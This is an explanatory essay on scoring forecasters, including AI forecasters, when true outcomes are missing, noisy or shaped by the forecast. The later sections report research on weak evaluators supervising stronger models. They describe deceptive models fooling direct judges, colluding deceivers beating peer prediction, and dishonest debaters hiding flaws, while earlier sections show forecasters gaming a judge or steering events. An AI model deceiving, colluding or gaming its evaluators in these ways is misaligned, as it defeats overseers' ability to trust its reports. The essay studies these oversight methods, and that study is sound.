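The Institute wants to know how much accuracy AI forecasters lose when they move from ordinary questions to "if" questions and then to questions about causes. About a year ago, it tested AI systems on "if" questions, and they did significantly worse than on ordinary ones. Experts there told Alexander that they expect gradual improvement and that AI systems probably still trail the best superforecasters on such questions.

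Real politics is harder to predict than a game, but Alexander argues that the drop in accuracy from one kind of question to another may be similar in both. This is another assumption that results transfer, here from games to the real world, and nobody has tested it yet.

### When no one would be left to score

Forecasts of human extinction have the same one-sided problem as "if" questions, because a judge can score them only if extinction doesn't happen. Suppose one forecaster puts the risk this century at 10% and another at 1%. Survival would favour the lower forecast by 0.99 to 0.90, or 1.1 to 1, while extinction, which no judge could score, would favour the higher one by 10 to 1.

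Proper scores therefore stop rewarding honesty. A forecaster who cares only about scores that someone will see does best to forecast 0%, whatever it believes, because a score will exist only if the event hasn't happened.

The judge can instead ask about smaller disasters and early warning signs, since people will still be alive to check the answers. The tournament's questions for 2030, for example, cover nuclear weapons and public health emergencies. To use those results to rank forecasters on extinction, the judge has to rely on the transfer premise again. The alternative is to give up on outcomes and score forecasters against one another's answers.

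## When the judge cannot verify the outcome or the forecast changes it

Many questions get an answer that may be wrong, such as a coroner's ruling on how someone died, a statistics office's estimate of last year's growth, or a panel's decision on whether a country broke a treaty. The judge scores forecasters against this answer, called the *record*, and often can't check it.

A proper score is computed from the outcome the judge records, so a forecaster gets its best expected score by reporting the probability that the judge will record "yes", even if that differs from the probability of the event.

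### Random mistakes

Suppose the judge gets one verdict in ten wrong, at random. When A says 80%, the event happens 80% of the time, but the judge writes "yes" only

0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 74%

of the time. A's expected score rises from 0.16 to 0.196 and B's from 0.24 to 0.244. A still wins, but its lead has shrunk by 40%.

In general, if a calibrated forecaster says 50% + d or 50% − d and the judge is wrong with probability e, the expected score is

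0.25 − d²(1 − 4e).

| Wrong verdicts | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.160 | 0.240 | 0.250 |
| 10% | 0.196 | 0.244 | 0.250 |
| 25% | 0.250 | 0.250 | 0.250 |
| 30% | 0.268 | 0.252 | 0.250 |
| 40% | 0.304 | 0.256 | 0.250 |

When one verdict in four is wrong, all three forecasters tie. Above that error rate the ranking reverses, and C, who knows nothing, comes first even while most verdicts are still right. The textbook *Machine Learning for Inverse Problems and Data Assimilation* (2024) describes how noise in the outcomes tends to favour forecasts that are more spread out, which for a yes-or-no question means closer to 50%.

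One remedy is to tell the forecasters about the mistakes and ask them to predict the verdicts. If one verdict in four is wrong, A would say 65% or 35% and B 55% or 45%, for expected scores of 0.2275 and 0.2475. A is ahead again, as Holzmann and Eulert's theorem implies, because A still knows everything relevant that B knows. The judge can get the same result without the forecasters' help by recalibrating their forecasts against the verdicts. Both methods, however, leave the judge with a forecast of 65% for an event that has an 80% chance of happening.

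### Correcting for a known error rate

If the judge knows how often it is wrong, it can correct the scores instead. Liu and Chen (2018), in *Surrogate Scoring Rules and a Uniform Dominant Truth Serum*, adapted a method that machine-learning researchers use for training data with wrong labels. Let e₁ be the chance that the judge writes "no" when the event happened, and e₀ the chance that it writes "yes" when it didn't. Let S(q, yes) and S(q, no) be the ordinary scores of a forecast q. When the verdict is yes, the corrected score is

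[(1 − e₀) × S(q, yes) − e₁ × S(q, no)] / (1 − e₀ − e₁),

and when it is no,

[(1 − e₁) × S(q, no) − e₀ × S(q, yes)] / (1 − e₀ − e₁).

With one verdict in ten wrong, a forecast of 80% gets −0.035 if the verdict is yes and 0.715 if it is no. A's expected score is then

0.74 × (−0.035) + 0.26 × 0.715 = 0.16,

exactly what it would be with perfect verdicts. Liu and Chen prove that this works for every strictly proper score. In the running example the correction restores A to 0.16 and B to 0.24 even when 40% of verdicts are wrong.

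Correcting the scores adds noise, so the judge needs more questions to tell A from B. By the sample-size formula used earlier, it needs about 53 questions with perfect verdicts. With corrected scores, it needs about 96 if 10% of verdicts are wrong, 285 if 25% are, and 1,900 if 40% are. Correction is still worthwhile at 10%, since the uncorrected scores would require about 170. When e₀ and e₁ add up to 1, the verdicts carry no information about the events, and no correction can help.

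The judge also has to know the error rates. *Replication Markets* (2020) used this kind of scoring for questions that would never settle, and describes the remaining challenge as finding a stand-in for the truth whose error rates are known. The project estimated the rates from the forecasters' own answers, which is a form of peer prediction. A judge who can establish the truth with extra work could recheck a random sample of verdicts instead. If it rechecks 100 and finds 10 wrong, the true error rate is probably between about 4% and 16%.

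Overestimating the judge's error rate can be worse than underestimating it. A judge that assumes a 10% error rate ranks A, B and C correctly as long as the real rate is below 30%, which is a little better than not correcting at all. But if the judge assumes 25% when its verdicts are perfect, the corrected score rewards exaggeration, and A would score best by forecasting 100% and 0%.

### Predicting the judge

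The correction assumes that once we know whether the event happened, the forecast gives no further information about whether the judge got it wrong. This is reasonable for typing errors but much less reasonable when the verdict is the judge's own opinion, because a forecaster can learn what influences the judge's opinions.

Suppose the judge decides each question by believing a particular newspaper, which is right 70% of the time. Forecaster M knows nothing about the events but knows how the paper will report them, so it predicts every verdict with complete certainty. Another forecaster knows every true answer and says so. Their Brier scores are:

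| Forecaster | Scored against the verdicts | Scored against the truth |
|---|---|---|
| Knows every true answer | 0.300 | 0 |
| A | 0.268 | 0.160 |
| C | 0.250 | 0.250 |
| M | 0 | 0.300 |

The judge ranks the forecasters in exactly the wrong order. If A found out which newspaper the judge reads, it could get a perfect score by ignoring its own signal and copying M.

Correcting for the 30% error rate widens M's lead. The forecaster who knows every answer gets an expected corrected score of 0, as it should, but M gets −0.75. M knows which verdicts will be wrong, and the correction counts its success on those questions as extra accuracy.

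Asking more questions doesn't help either. M never scores worse than the forecaster who knows the truth, and has a 97% chance of being ahead after 10 questions and 99.9% after 20. When the mistakes are random, the judge starts out uncertain and may look for a better record. Here it quickly becomes confident in the wrong ranking and can't detect the problem from the scores.

### Forecasting a researcher's verdicts

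Some forecasters have deliberately predicted a judge's verdict. *[Part 1] Amplifying generalist research via forecasting* describes a 2019 experiment whose organisers wanted answers to questions too vague for an ordinary forecasting contest, such as whether Britain's laws before the Industrial Revolution favoured industry more than those of continental Europe. No event will ever settle that question, so the forecasters predicted what Elizabeth Van Nostrand, a researcher known for checking the claims in books, would conclude after looking into it.

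She took ten claims from a history of the Industrial Revolution and spent three minutes on a first estimate of each. Forecasters then predicted how credible she would find each claim after about 45 minutes of research. She judged eight of the ten, picked at random. Because the forecasters didn't know which claims she would judge, they had a reason to work on all of them. In principle, the same method could cover hundreds of claims even if she judged only a few.

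One group of forecasters came from a mailing list for people interested in forecasting, and the other came from a website for paid online tasks. The first group's combined forecast did about as well as giving a 70% probability to something that then happens. The online workers' combined forecast and Van Nostrand's own first estimates did about as well as giving it 5%. Per unit of cost, the first group provided about 72% as much information as paying Van Nostrand to do the research, while the online workers provided a negative amount.

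This shows that outsiders can predict a careful researcher's conclusions. It is less clear whether the better group knew more history or more about Van Nostrand, because the online workers didn't know who would judge the claims, and they put in less effort.

Her verdicts seem a good substitute for what she would conclude with more time. She researched two of the claims for another three hours each and reconsidered the rest a week later, and her answers stayed consistent. But consistent answers can still be wrong, and the organisers' estimate of the forecasts' value assumed that her verdicts were unbiased. They acknowledge that how much the results mean depends on how much one trusts her. Her verdicts may be enough for a grantmaker who would have followed her advice anyway, but a historian would want separate evidence that she is usually right.

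The organisers suggest asking forecasters for their own beliefs as well as their predictions of her verdict. Someone who predicts her verdict accurately but disagrees with it may know something she doesn't. This is a sensible way to find people worth listening to, but M could still predict her verdict perfectly and invent a disagreement, because nobody scores the stated beliefs.

Another weakness was that Van Nostrand read the forecasters' sources and arguments, with their probabilities and general opinions removed, before reaching her verdicts. This saved her some work, but it also gave the forecasters a chance to sway her towards the verdicts they had predicted. The organisers list this among the experiment's problems.

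### Forecasts that make themselves true

Forecasters can influence events as well as verdicts. Suppose a famous forecaster announces the chance that a bank will fail, and depositors react so strongly that the bank then fails with exactly that probability. Every possible announcement is now calibrated. A forecast of q has an expected Brier score of

q(1 − q),

which is 0.25 for 50%, 0.09 for 10% or 90%, and zero for 0% or 100%. A forecaster who knows nothing about banks can get a perfect score by announcing certainty, and it makes no difference to the score whether the bank survives. If the forecaster tosses a coin for each of a hundred banks, its record will also have perfect resolution. So a good score no longer proves that a forecaster had good information.

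Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023), in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, explain why proper scores fail here. Let f(q) be the chance of the event once the forecaster has announced q. The expected Brier score is

(q − f(q))² + f(q)(1 − f(q)).

The first term penalises inaccuracy, as before. The second measures how unpredictable the event is. When forecasts can't affect events, that term doesn't depend on the report, so the forecaster can ignore it. But if the forecast can affect the event, the forecaster can improve its score by making the event more predictable, even if that makes the forecast somewhat less accurate.

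They call a forecast a *fixed point* if it is still correct after the forecaster announces it, and use this as their standard of honesty. In their own bank example,

f(q) = q − 1.5(q − 0.1)(q − 0.6)(q − 0.9),

so the fixed points are 10%, 60% and 90%. A forecaster could honestly say 10%, and the bank would probably survive. That has an expected score of 0.09. But announcing 100% pushes the chance of failure to 94.6% and has an expected score of 0.054, the best available. The forecaster does best by nearly ruining the bank and slightly overstating the danger.

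Even weak influence can distort a forecast somewhat. Suppose A's signal justifies 80%, and each percentage point A adds to its forecast raises the chance of the event by a fifth of a point. A's best report is then 90%, which raises the true chance to 82%. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that for any strictly proper score there are cases like this, where influence is weak and the only fixed point isn't the best report. They also show that if the forecaster's influence follows a randomly chosen smooth curve, then under mild conditions the best report is almost never a fixed point, unless it is 0% or 100%.

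For yes-or-no questions and the Brier score, however, the gap between the forecast and the resulting chance is at most the strength of the influence (a fifth in this example) multiplied by the forecast's distance from 50%. A's gap of 8 points equals this limit. When Oesterheld and colleagues simulated questions with five possible answers, the best reports were also often inaccurate. The average distance between the reported and actual probabilities, treated as points in space, was 0.10.

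A forecaster with enough influence over an event can outscore an informed forecaster without knowing anything itself. If each percentage point C adds to its forecast raises the chance of the event by 0.7 of a point, C can announce 100% and the event will happen 85% of the time. C's expected score is 0.15, better than the 0.16 that A gets from its knowledge of events it can't affect.

### What the judge can recover

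For yes-or-no questions, a different score can bring the forecaster's best report as close to a fixed point as the judge likes, provided the judge knows a limit on the forecaster's influence. Oesterheld and colleagues construct such scores using exponential functions, but prove that any score with this property must reward accuracy vastly more at some probabilities than at others, which is a serious flaw in practice. They compare it to paying an expert millions of dollars for accuracy near two-thirds and a few cents for accuracy near one-half. If the question has several fixed points, the score still favours the highest or the lowest. For questions with three or more possible answers, no proper score can bring the best report arbitrarily close to a fixed point.

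A more promising approach is to stop rewarding the forecaster for its influence on the outcome. The forecaster announces a forecast, works out how likely the event would be given that announcement, announces that probability instead, and repeats. In the example with A, starting from 50%, the forecasts would be 74%, 78.8% and 79.8%, eventually settling at 80%. In the bank example, any start below 60% leads to 10% and any start above it leads to 90%. The final forecast is honest in both cases, but the bank's chances depend on the starting forecast. Oesterheld and colleagues also show that prices in a prediction market come close to a fixed point, a forecast that remains accurate once announced, if no trader has much weight.

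Comparing two forecasters on the same event removes the unpredictability term f(q)(1 − f(q)), which is in both scores and cancels out when the judge subtracts one from the other. *Joint Scoring Rules* (Hudson, 2024) applies this idea to forecasts that guide a decision. Suppose a city is choosing between a plan with a 50% chance of success and another with a 25% chance, and will adopt whichever gets the higher forecast. An honest expert who is scored alone expects a log score of 0.69, where lower is better. If the expert falsely gives the first plan a 20% chance, the city adopts the worse plan, whose outcome is easier to predict, and the expert's expected score improves to 0.56.

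Hudson proves that if two or more forecasters each receive their own score minus the average of the others', and the city combines their forecasts with a suitable rule, the city will choose the best plan in every equilibrium (where no forecaster can gain by changing only its own report). A forecaster gains nothing by steering the city towards a predictable plan, because doing so raises its rivals' scores as much as its own. In small simulations, training AI models this way prevented them from learning to steer the decision, and stopped models that already did so.

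But the proof assumes that all the forecasters know the true probabilities. Our judge is trying to detect unequal information, which Hudson leaves for later work. Suppose the bank fails with whatever probability A announces, and B always says 50%. They tie if A also says 50%, but if A says 100%, the bank fails and A wins by 0.25. Subtracting B's score doesn't discourage A from causing the failure, because B can't foresee it.

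The judge can avoid all this by sealing the forecasts until the outcome is known, since a forecast that nobody reads can't start a bank run. Sealed forecasts are useless for decisions, so the judge could seal only a random few and score only those. The published forecasts can still do harm, but the forecaster is no longer rewarded for making them come true. This approach assumes the forecaster has no other way to affect the event.

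### When a fallible record still ranks correctly

A record doesn't have to be right every time. Suppose two forecasters report a and b, and the record is y. Their gap in Brier score is

(b − y)² − (a − y)² = (b − a)(a + b − 2y).

The right-hand side has no y² term, so the expected gap depends on y only through its mean. If the record's errors average zero whatever the forecasters knew beforehand, the expected gap is the same as it would be with the true outcomes.

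Hoga and Dimitriadis (2021) prove in *On Testing Equal Conditional Predictive Ability Under Measurement Error* that this holds only for squared error and a family of related scores. This property is useful for quantities like economic growth, which statisticians can only estimate. It doesn't hold for absolute error, which economists have often used to compare forecasts of growth and inflation. In simulations with such unsuitable scores, the errors in the comparison grew with the sample size.

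A better record of the outcome still helps, because it makes the same gap between forecasts easier to see. Hoga and Dimitriadis compared forecasts of US growth made one quarter ahead with older ones. The newer forecasts were better, as expected, and the evidence was clearest with a measure of growth that combined spending and income data.

Yes-or-no verdicts don't normally meet this condition. With one mistake in ten, the judge writes "yes" 74% of the time when the chance is 80%, so the record is too low on average for likely events and too high for unlikely ones. Liu and Chen's correction removes this bias. For the Brier score, it has the same effect on the gap as counting each "yes" as 1.125 and each "no" as −0.125, and

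0.74 × 1.125 − 0.26 × 0.125 = 0.8.

If the judge can't correct the record, it can rank two forecasts reliably only when they are far enough apart. The formula for the gap shows that the judge will favour whichever forecast is closer to the average record. If A says 80% and B says 60%, A ranks higher as long as the judge writes "yes" more than 70% of the time. If B says 40%, that threshold falls to 60%. A forecast that is exactly right therefore still ranks higher if the bias is smaller than half the distance between the two forecasts. *Rank-invariance conditions for the comparison of volatility forecasts* (Palandri, 2022) derives similar limits for forecasts of how much prices fluctuate, beyond which measurement error can't change the ranking.

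None of this protects against M, whose forecasts follow the judge's mistakes. To detect M, the judge needs some true outcomes, even if they are hard to obtain. About 53 thoroughly checked questions are enough to tell A from B, and they would also expose M, because its score would go from 0 on the ordinary verdicts to about 0.30 on the checked ones. The judge should pick these questions at random and not reveal which they are until the forecasts are in, or M will forecast honestly only on those.

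## Ranking forecasters without outcomes

The judge could expose M because it had some true outcomes to check M against. Without any, it has to rank forecasters by whether each one's answers are consistent with one another, how those answers relate to other people's, or how well the forecaster can defend them in an argument.

### Consistency checks

A forecaster who gives Argentina a 50% chance of winning the football World Cup must give it at least a 50% chance of getting past the group stage. If the forecaster says 40% for the group stage, even a judge who knows nothing about football can tell that one of the two forecasts is wrong, though not which. In *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks*, Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr (2023) built tests from rules like this for AI systems whose answers people can't grade directly.

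One test of the idea used chess programs, which already play far better than any human. Rotating the board doesn't change who is winning if there are no pawns and neither side can castle. But the program Leela Chess Zero sometimes gave very different evaluations of the same position after a rotation. Its evaluations run from −1 for a loss to 1 for a win, and they changed by more than 0.25 in only 0.6% of 200,000 random positions.

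Language models did much worse at forecasting. The table gives the share of tests in which two OpenAI models broke a rule badly, meaning by more than 0.2 on a scale from 0 to 1:

| Rule | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| An event and its opposite add up to 100% | 52.6% | 10.9% |
| Rewording a question doesn't change the answer | 30.8% | 12.5% |
| Sports records and running totals never go backwards | 42.0% | 16.0% |
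| Conditional probabilities obey Bayes' rule | 68.6% | 58.8% |

When Fluri and his co-authors told GPT-4 to also consider the opposite question, bad failures of the first rule fell to 2.9%, but failures of the rewording rule rose to 17.3%. Passing one check is therefore weak evidence that a forecaster would pass the others.

These models are old, and what matters to the judge is whether inconsistency reveals anything about accuracy. Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024), in *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, tested this with ten rules. They measured inconsistency by how much a bettor could be certain of winning against the forecaster. For example, suppose a forecaster gives an event 50% and its opposite 60%. Someone who says 45% and 55% instead will have a total log score about 0.01 better whether or not the event happens. In general, if the forecaster gives the event p and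 its opposite r, the guaranteed improvement is

−2 ln(√(p(1 − r)) + √((1 − p)r)),

which is zero exactly when p + r = 1. So a judge can prove that a pair of forecasts needs correcting without waiting for the outcome.

They then ran a range of language models on these checks and on questions with known outcomes. Models that were more inconsistent overall tended to have worse Brier scores, with a correlation between 0.49 and 0.85 depending on the question set and on how they measured inconsistency. The best single check tested whether a model's probability for P, multiplied by its probability for Q given P, equals its probability for both. On questions from forecasting websites, inconsistency on this check had a correlation with the Brier score that reached 0.92. Checking that the probabilities of an event and its opposite add up to 100% was less dependable, with a correlation of 0.60 on those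 questions and −0.36 on questions written from news articles.

Part of the link between consistency and accuracy exists because more capable models do better at most things. The models' error rates on a general-knowledge exam also correlated with their Brier scores, at 0.55 and 0.38 on the two sets, though less strongly than overall inconsistency did. When Paleka and colleagues corrected a model's forecasts to make them more consistent, its accuracy did not reliably improve.

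A forecaster can be consistent without being accurate. If C treats every event as an independent coin toss, it gives 50% for each event, 25% for two events both happening and 75% for at least one of them, and it passes all ten checks. Now suppose A gives 80% to events that have an 80% chance, but gives their opposites 30% instead of 20%. A always fails the check that the two probabilities sum to 100%, yet its average Brier score over both kinds of question is 0.165, far better than C's 0.25. Ranking by consistency would put C first, just as it would put a beginner who called every chess position equal above Leela.

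Like calibration, consistency doesn't require a forecaster to know anything. A failed consistency check proves that there is a mistake somewhere, which is useful to someone about to rely on the forecast. Passing every check is much less informative, especially if the forecaster knows that the judge is checking.

### Scoring against the crowd

The judge can also replace the missing outcome with other people's forecasts. Witkowski, Atanasov and colleagues (2017), in *Proper Proxy Scoring Rules*, worked out when this is sound. Let t be the true probability of an event and z a stand-in for the outcome, such as an average of many forecasts. The judge scores a forecast q by its squared gap from z. If z equals t on average, the expected score is

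(q − t)² + variance of z.

The forecaster can't affect the variance, so it does best by reporting t. Witkowski and his co-authors prove that this squared score is strictly proper exactly when the stand-in is unbiased in this sense.

A good stand-in for the outcome would even be better than the outcome itself. If the stand-in were the true probability, which replaying a saved game many times can approximate, the judge could rank forecasters A and B from a single question.

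The difficulty is finding an unbiased stand-in. The average forecast tends to be too close to 50%, because each forecaster has only part of the evidence and hedges accordingly. Witkowski and his co-authors therefore push the average m away from the middle, using

z = m² / (m² + (1 − m)²),

which turns 70% into about 84%. They tested this on the Good Judgment Project's geopolitical questions, with 426 forecasters and 98 questions. Scores against the adjusted average predicted how accurate a forecaster would be on other questions almost as well as scores against real outcomes did, provided there were few questions to score.

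But the right adjustment depends on how the forecasters' knowledge overlaps. Imagine a large crowd of forecasters like B, each with a separate copy of A's signal. A third of the copies are wrong, independently of one another. When A says 80%, two thirds of the crowd say 60% and the rest say 40%, for an average of only 53%. A judge who knew how the errors arose could work back from 53% to 80%. The formula above gives 57%. In a different crowd, everyone shares B's own copy and makes the same mistakes. The table shows the average squared gap from several stand-ins, where lower is better:

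| Stand-in for the outcome | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| True probability | 0 | 0.080 | 0.090 |
| Average of a crowd with separate copies | 0.071 | 0.009 | 0.001 |
| The same average, correctly adjusted | 0 | 0.080 | 0.090 |
| Average of a crowd that shares B's copy | 0.080 | 0 | 0.010 |

With separate copies, the crowd's forecasts contain everything A knows, and the judge only has to work out how to interpret them. If the copy is shared, the forecasts contain only what B knows. A then ranks last, behind C, and neither adjusting for this nor adding more forecasters of the same kind can put it first.

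### Asking forecasters to predict each other

The judge can also tell forecasters in advance that it will score them against their peers. In *reciprocal scoring*, each forecaster tries to predict what other capable forecasters will say. Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday 11/15* explains that the hope is that forecasters who expect each other to aim for accuracy will all settle on the most accurate answer without consulting each other.

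Reciprocal scoring rates forecasters on how well they predict their peers' forecasts. In an experiment in *Reciprocal Scoring* (Karger, Monrad and colleagues, 2021), people randomly assigned to this method were as accurate as people scored on real outcomes, and both groups were more accurate than a control group. So predicting one's peers needn't make forecasts worse, at least on questions whose outcomes become known. *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock) proposes using the method with top forecasters on matters that can't be scored against outcomes, such as long-range scenarios and the quality of explanations.

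The experiment doesn't show what happens when one forecaster knows much more than the rest and is aware of it. If A expects the judge to compare it with B, its best report is no longer 80% but its best guess at B's forecast, which is

2/3 × 60% + 1/3 × 40% = 53%.

A's forecasts would still reflect what it knows, because it would say 53% on some questions and 47% on others, and the event would happen 80% of the time when it said 53%. But anyone who took the forecasts at face value would learn very little, and the judge would need outcomes to recalibrate them.

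Kong and Schoenebeck give a simpler example. Maine is the US state closest to Africa, but most people guess Florida. An expert who expects to be scored on agreement with the crowd therefore has an incentive to say Florida too.

### Surprisingly popular answers

In 2017, Drazen Prelec, Sebastian Seung and John McCoy proposed a way to keep experts from being outvoted. The judge asks each person for an answer and a prediction of how many others will give it. It then picks the answer that is more popular than people predicted.

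Say that 70% of a crowd answer Florida and 30% answer Maine. Those who say Florida have never thought of Maine and expect only 5% to choose it. Those who say Maine know it is a hard question and expect 20% to get it right. The average prediction for Maine is

0.7 × 5% + 0.3 × 20% = 9.5%.

Since 30% chose Maine, more than predicted, it is the surprisingly popular answer and wins despite being in the minority. The judge can then use it as a proxy outcome and give the better score to whoever said Maine.

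This works because only the experts know what both groups think. But people with a fringe belief can be in the same position. Suppose 10% of a crowd believe that the moon landings were faked and expect 15% to agree with them, while everyone else expects 3%. The average prediction is 4.2%, less than the actual 10%, so "faked" is also surprisingly popular. And if nobody in the crowd has heard that Maine is closer, asking about other people's answers won't reveal it.

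Kong and Schoenebeck use the same asymmetry to rank people by expertise. They assume that people with more expertise know the beliefs of people with less, which is close to the nested information in Holzmann and Eulert's theorem. Participants give their own answer and may also predict what less informed people would say. With enough similar questions, an algorithm can recover the ranking from these reports if everyone behaves rationally. The assumption is reasonable for a teacher who can guess how a careless student would mark an essay. It is less safe for rival schools of thought, since a crank can often describe the mainstream view better than a mainstream expert can describe the crank's.

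### Peer prediction

*Peer prediction* doesn't require forecasters to agree. It rewards an answer for making other people's answers easier to predict. Qiu, Carroll and Allen (2026), in *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision*, adapted the method to language models. Their procedure uses several participants and an evaluator, which may know much less than they do:

1. Pick one participant as the source and another as the target.
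2. Ask the evaluator how probable the target's answer is, given only the question.
3. Show the evaluator the source's answer and ask again.
4. Give the source the increase in the logarithm of that probability.
5. Repeat for the other pairs, and add up what each participant earned as a source.

In symbols, a source with answer a_s earns

ln Pr(a_t | a_s) − ln Pr(a_t)

for each target answer a_t. The true answer appears nowhere.

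One can try this on A, B and C, together with a twin of B whose copy of A's signal has its own independent errors. The evaluator knows how often their answers agree but nothing about the weather. Before it sees A's answer, it gives B's answer a probability of 1/2. Afterwards it says 2/3 if the two agree, which they do two times in three, and 1/3 if they don't. A's expected reward is

2/3 × ln(4/3) + 1/3 × ln(2/3) = 0.057.

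A earns another 0.057 for helping to predict the twin. B also earns 0.057 for helping to predict A, but only 0.006 for helping to predict the twin, because B and the twin agree just five times in nine. C always gives the same answer, so it doesn't help to predict anyone else's.

| Participant | Total expected reward |
|---|---|
| A | 0.113 |
| B | 0.063 |
| B's twin | 0.063 |
| C | 0 |

The judge ranks the forecasters correctly without using any outcomes. A ranks first because A's signal is what B and its twin have in common.

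This is also the method's weakness, because the evaluator can reward whatever the participants have in common but can't tell whether it is evidence. If two more forecasters who know nothing both copy the same horoscope, each predicts the other perfectly and scores ln 2, or 0.693, about six times as much as A. Kong and Schoenebeck describe the same problem in student peer grading. Students who check only the grammar will agree with each other more often than students who think about the argument, so an ordinary peer-prediction scheme rewards the lazier work more.

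Qiu and his co-authors prove that honesty is an equilibrium under the method if all participants and evaluators share the same *prior*, meaning that they agree beforehand on how probable every combination of answers is. Nobody can then expect to gain by lying while the others are honest, and no other equilibrium gives anyone a higher expected reward. The horoscope readers don't contradict this, because the theorem assumes that each participant has one private answer, to report or distort, and no second signal to coordinate on.

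A shared prior is an unrealistic assumption for people with different educations or models with different training data, and a second theorem relaxes it. If there are many participants and evaluators, and their priors all come from the same population, honesty is still approximately an equilibrium, because a lie that would fool one evaluator is unlikely to fool them all.

### Weak evaluators and strong models

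Qiu and colleagues tested the method on 37,079 questions in 85 subjects, using models with 135 million to 405 billion parameters. Parameters are the adjustable numbers inside a model, and models with more of them are usually more capable. The researchers hid the correct answers from the evaluators and used them only to check the results.

The first test was whether a weak evaluator could rank stronger models. A 7-billion-parameter evaluator scored three versions of Llama 3.1, with 8, 70 and 405 billion parameters. Larger versions tended to receive higher scores. Across subjects, a model's average score had a correlation of about 0.5 with its accuracy, but the correlation was 0.80 in mathematics, 0.02 in the humanities and −0.56 in general knowledge. The method seems to need answers that include reasoning others can retrace, and it does badly on questions that only test recall of a fact.

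They also used the scores for training. They first trained an 8-billion-parameter model on 50,000 deceptive answers, which made it much less accurate. They then trained it to prefer answers with high peer-prediction scores over those with low ones. This second round of training recovered most of the lost accuracy, even though the evaluator had only 135 million parameters, a sixtieth of the model's size. It also worked better than training on the verdicts of a 7-billion-parameter model that judged each answer directly.

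Researchers told some copies of a model to answer honestly and others to deceive, then measured how well each method's scores separated the two. When a model judged the answers directly, it did worse than random guessing against deceivers 5 to 20 times its size. Peer prediction became more resistant to deception as the gap in size grew, and still worked when the participants were over 100 times as large as the evaluator.

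Their explanation is that a capable evaluator can work out much of the answer alone, so the source's answer changes its predictions only a little. A weak evaluator relies on the source, so an honest source helps it a lot and a deceptive one misleads it badly, which widens the gap between the two sources' scores. The trend also appeared with a model that had learned to mislead people through ordinary training on human feedback, without being told to deceive.

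This is encouraging for a judge who knows less than the forecasters, but the results varied. In one comparison, an evaluator with 360 million parameters scored the honest copy of a 3-billion-parameter model higher on 80% of questions. In another, a 3-billion-parameter evaluator did so for a 7-billion-parameter model on only 44% of questions, which is worse than chance.

A separate test looked at whether individual answers were correct, using participants with between 0.5 and 8 billion parameters. These are the correlations between score and correctness:

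| Size of evaluator | Peer prediction | Direct judging |
|---|---|---|
| 135 million | 0.10 | 0.04 |
| 0.5 billion | 0.19 | −0.02 |
| 3 billion | −0.04 | 0.19 |
| 7 billion | −0.16 | 0.24 |

With the largest evaluator, correct answers tended to get lower peer-prediction scores than wrong ones. Correlations with a yes-or-no variable are usually small, as the paper points out, but that doesn't explain why this one is negative. Before using the method, a judge should try several evaluators on questions with known answers, as the paper recommends.

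Collusion is the larger problem. With four participants and a 7-billion-parameter evaluator, a single deceiver lost, but two or three won. A 360-million-parameter evaluator did better, with mixed results only when three of the four participants were deceptive. No theorem covers participants who coordinate their lies, and Qiu and his co-authors leave this to future research. This gap matters particularly for AI systems because copies of one model can give the same false answer without communicating.

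All these questions had answers that someone already knew, and the models explained their reasoning, typically in 300 to 1,000 words. Forecasts are a harder case because forecasters can have only their evidence in common before an event happens, whereas two good mathematicians will reach the same answer because it is right. Nobody seems to have tested the method on forecasts at this scale.

### Specialists who can only rule things out

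Sometimes no judge knows the full answer, but several each know part of it. A heart specialist who can't diagnose a patient may still be sure that the problem isn't the heart. *Towards Scalable Oversight via Partitioned Human Supervision* (Yin, Ishida and Sugiyama, 2025) shows how to measure an AI system's accuracy from such partial judgments.

Suppose each question has K possible answers, with one specialist for each. The judge picks a specialist at random and asks only whether that person's answer is the correct one. Consider the questions on which the specialist says no. If the AI system is right, it has certainly avoided the answer that the specialist ruled out. If it is wrong, it has avoided it with probability (K − 2)/(K − 1). Let q be the share of these questions on which it avoids the ruled-out answer. Its accuracy is then

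(K − 1)q − (K − 2).

With four possible answers, a system that avoids the one the judge can rule out 93.3% of the time is right 80% of the time. Because the judge doesn't know the full answers, it needs about 3.5 times as many questions in this case as it would if it did.

This solution works well for diagnosis, where the patient already either has the disease or doesn't, and a specialist can recognise its absence. It helps little with forecasting an election, because no specialist can rule out a candidate with certainty before the vote.

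### Judging the arguments

Goldman's novice couldn't assess the experts' arguments on his own, but he might do better if the experts criticized each other's arguments. In 2018 Geoffrey Irving and colleagues proposed *debate* as a way to supervise AI systems. Two systems defend opposite answers, and each challenges the weakest step in the other's case until the dispute narrows to a claim the judge can check.

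*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from programming. One AI system submits a large change to a program. Another objects that a function returns the wrong value, and after a few exchanges they disagree only about which version of a software library the program uses. The judge can look that up without understanding the rest of the program.

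A dishonest debater can defeat this by breaking an easy question into very hard pieces. Its opponent may know that there is a flaw but be unable to find it, as happened in early experiments. Brown-Cohen and his co-authors therefore change the rules so that one debater, the prover, breaks its claim into smaller ones, and the other, the estimator, only says how probable each of them is. The prover must then pick one of these probabilities and say whether it is too high or too low. If neither side can locate the flaw, the estimator can give many of the smaller claims low probabilities, and the prover can't show that any of those probabilities is unreasonable.

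An honest estimator can provably win on average against a dishonest prover without needing much more computing power. But some true claims also lose. An honest prover is sure of winning only if its argument is *stable*, meaning that small changes in the probabilities of the smaller claims it rests on don't overturn the conclusion.

The proof covers questions whose answers can themselves be proved in steps the judge could check. Most forecasts can't be proved this way. A can show the judge its satellite picture, and B can dispute whether the picture is genuine. But whether the picture justifies an 80% chance of rain or only 60% depends on how often rain has followed similar pictures, and the judge needs outcomes to know that.

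The judge may also make mistakes. Lechner, Pathak and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate*, study AI systems that learn from a judge's verdicts. A few wrong labels cause about as many wrong answers in ordinary learning from examples, but in learning from debate each wrong verdict can cause many. For any number d above 1, they construct problems on which the best learner makes at most d mistakes with a perfect judge, but k wrong verdicts cause a number of mistakes proportional to d × k. They also find cases in which debaters who work against each other never learn the right answers, while debaters who cooperate learn them after a few mistakes.

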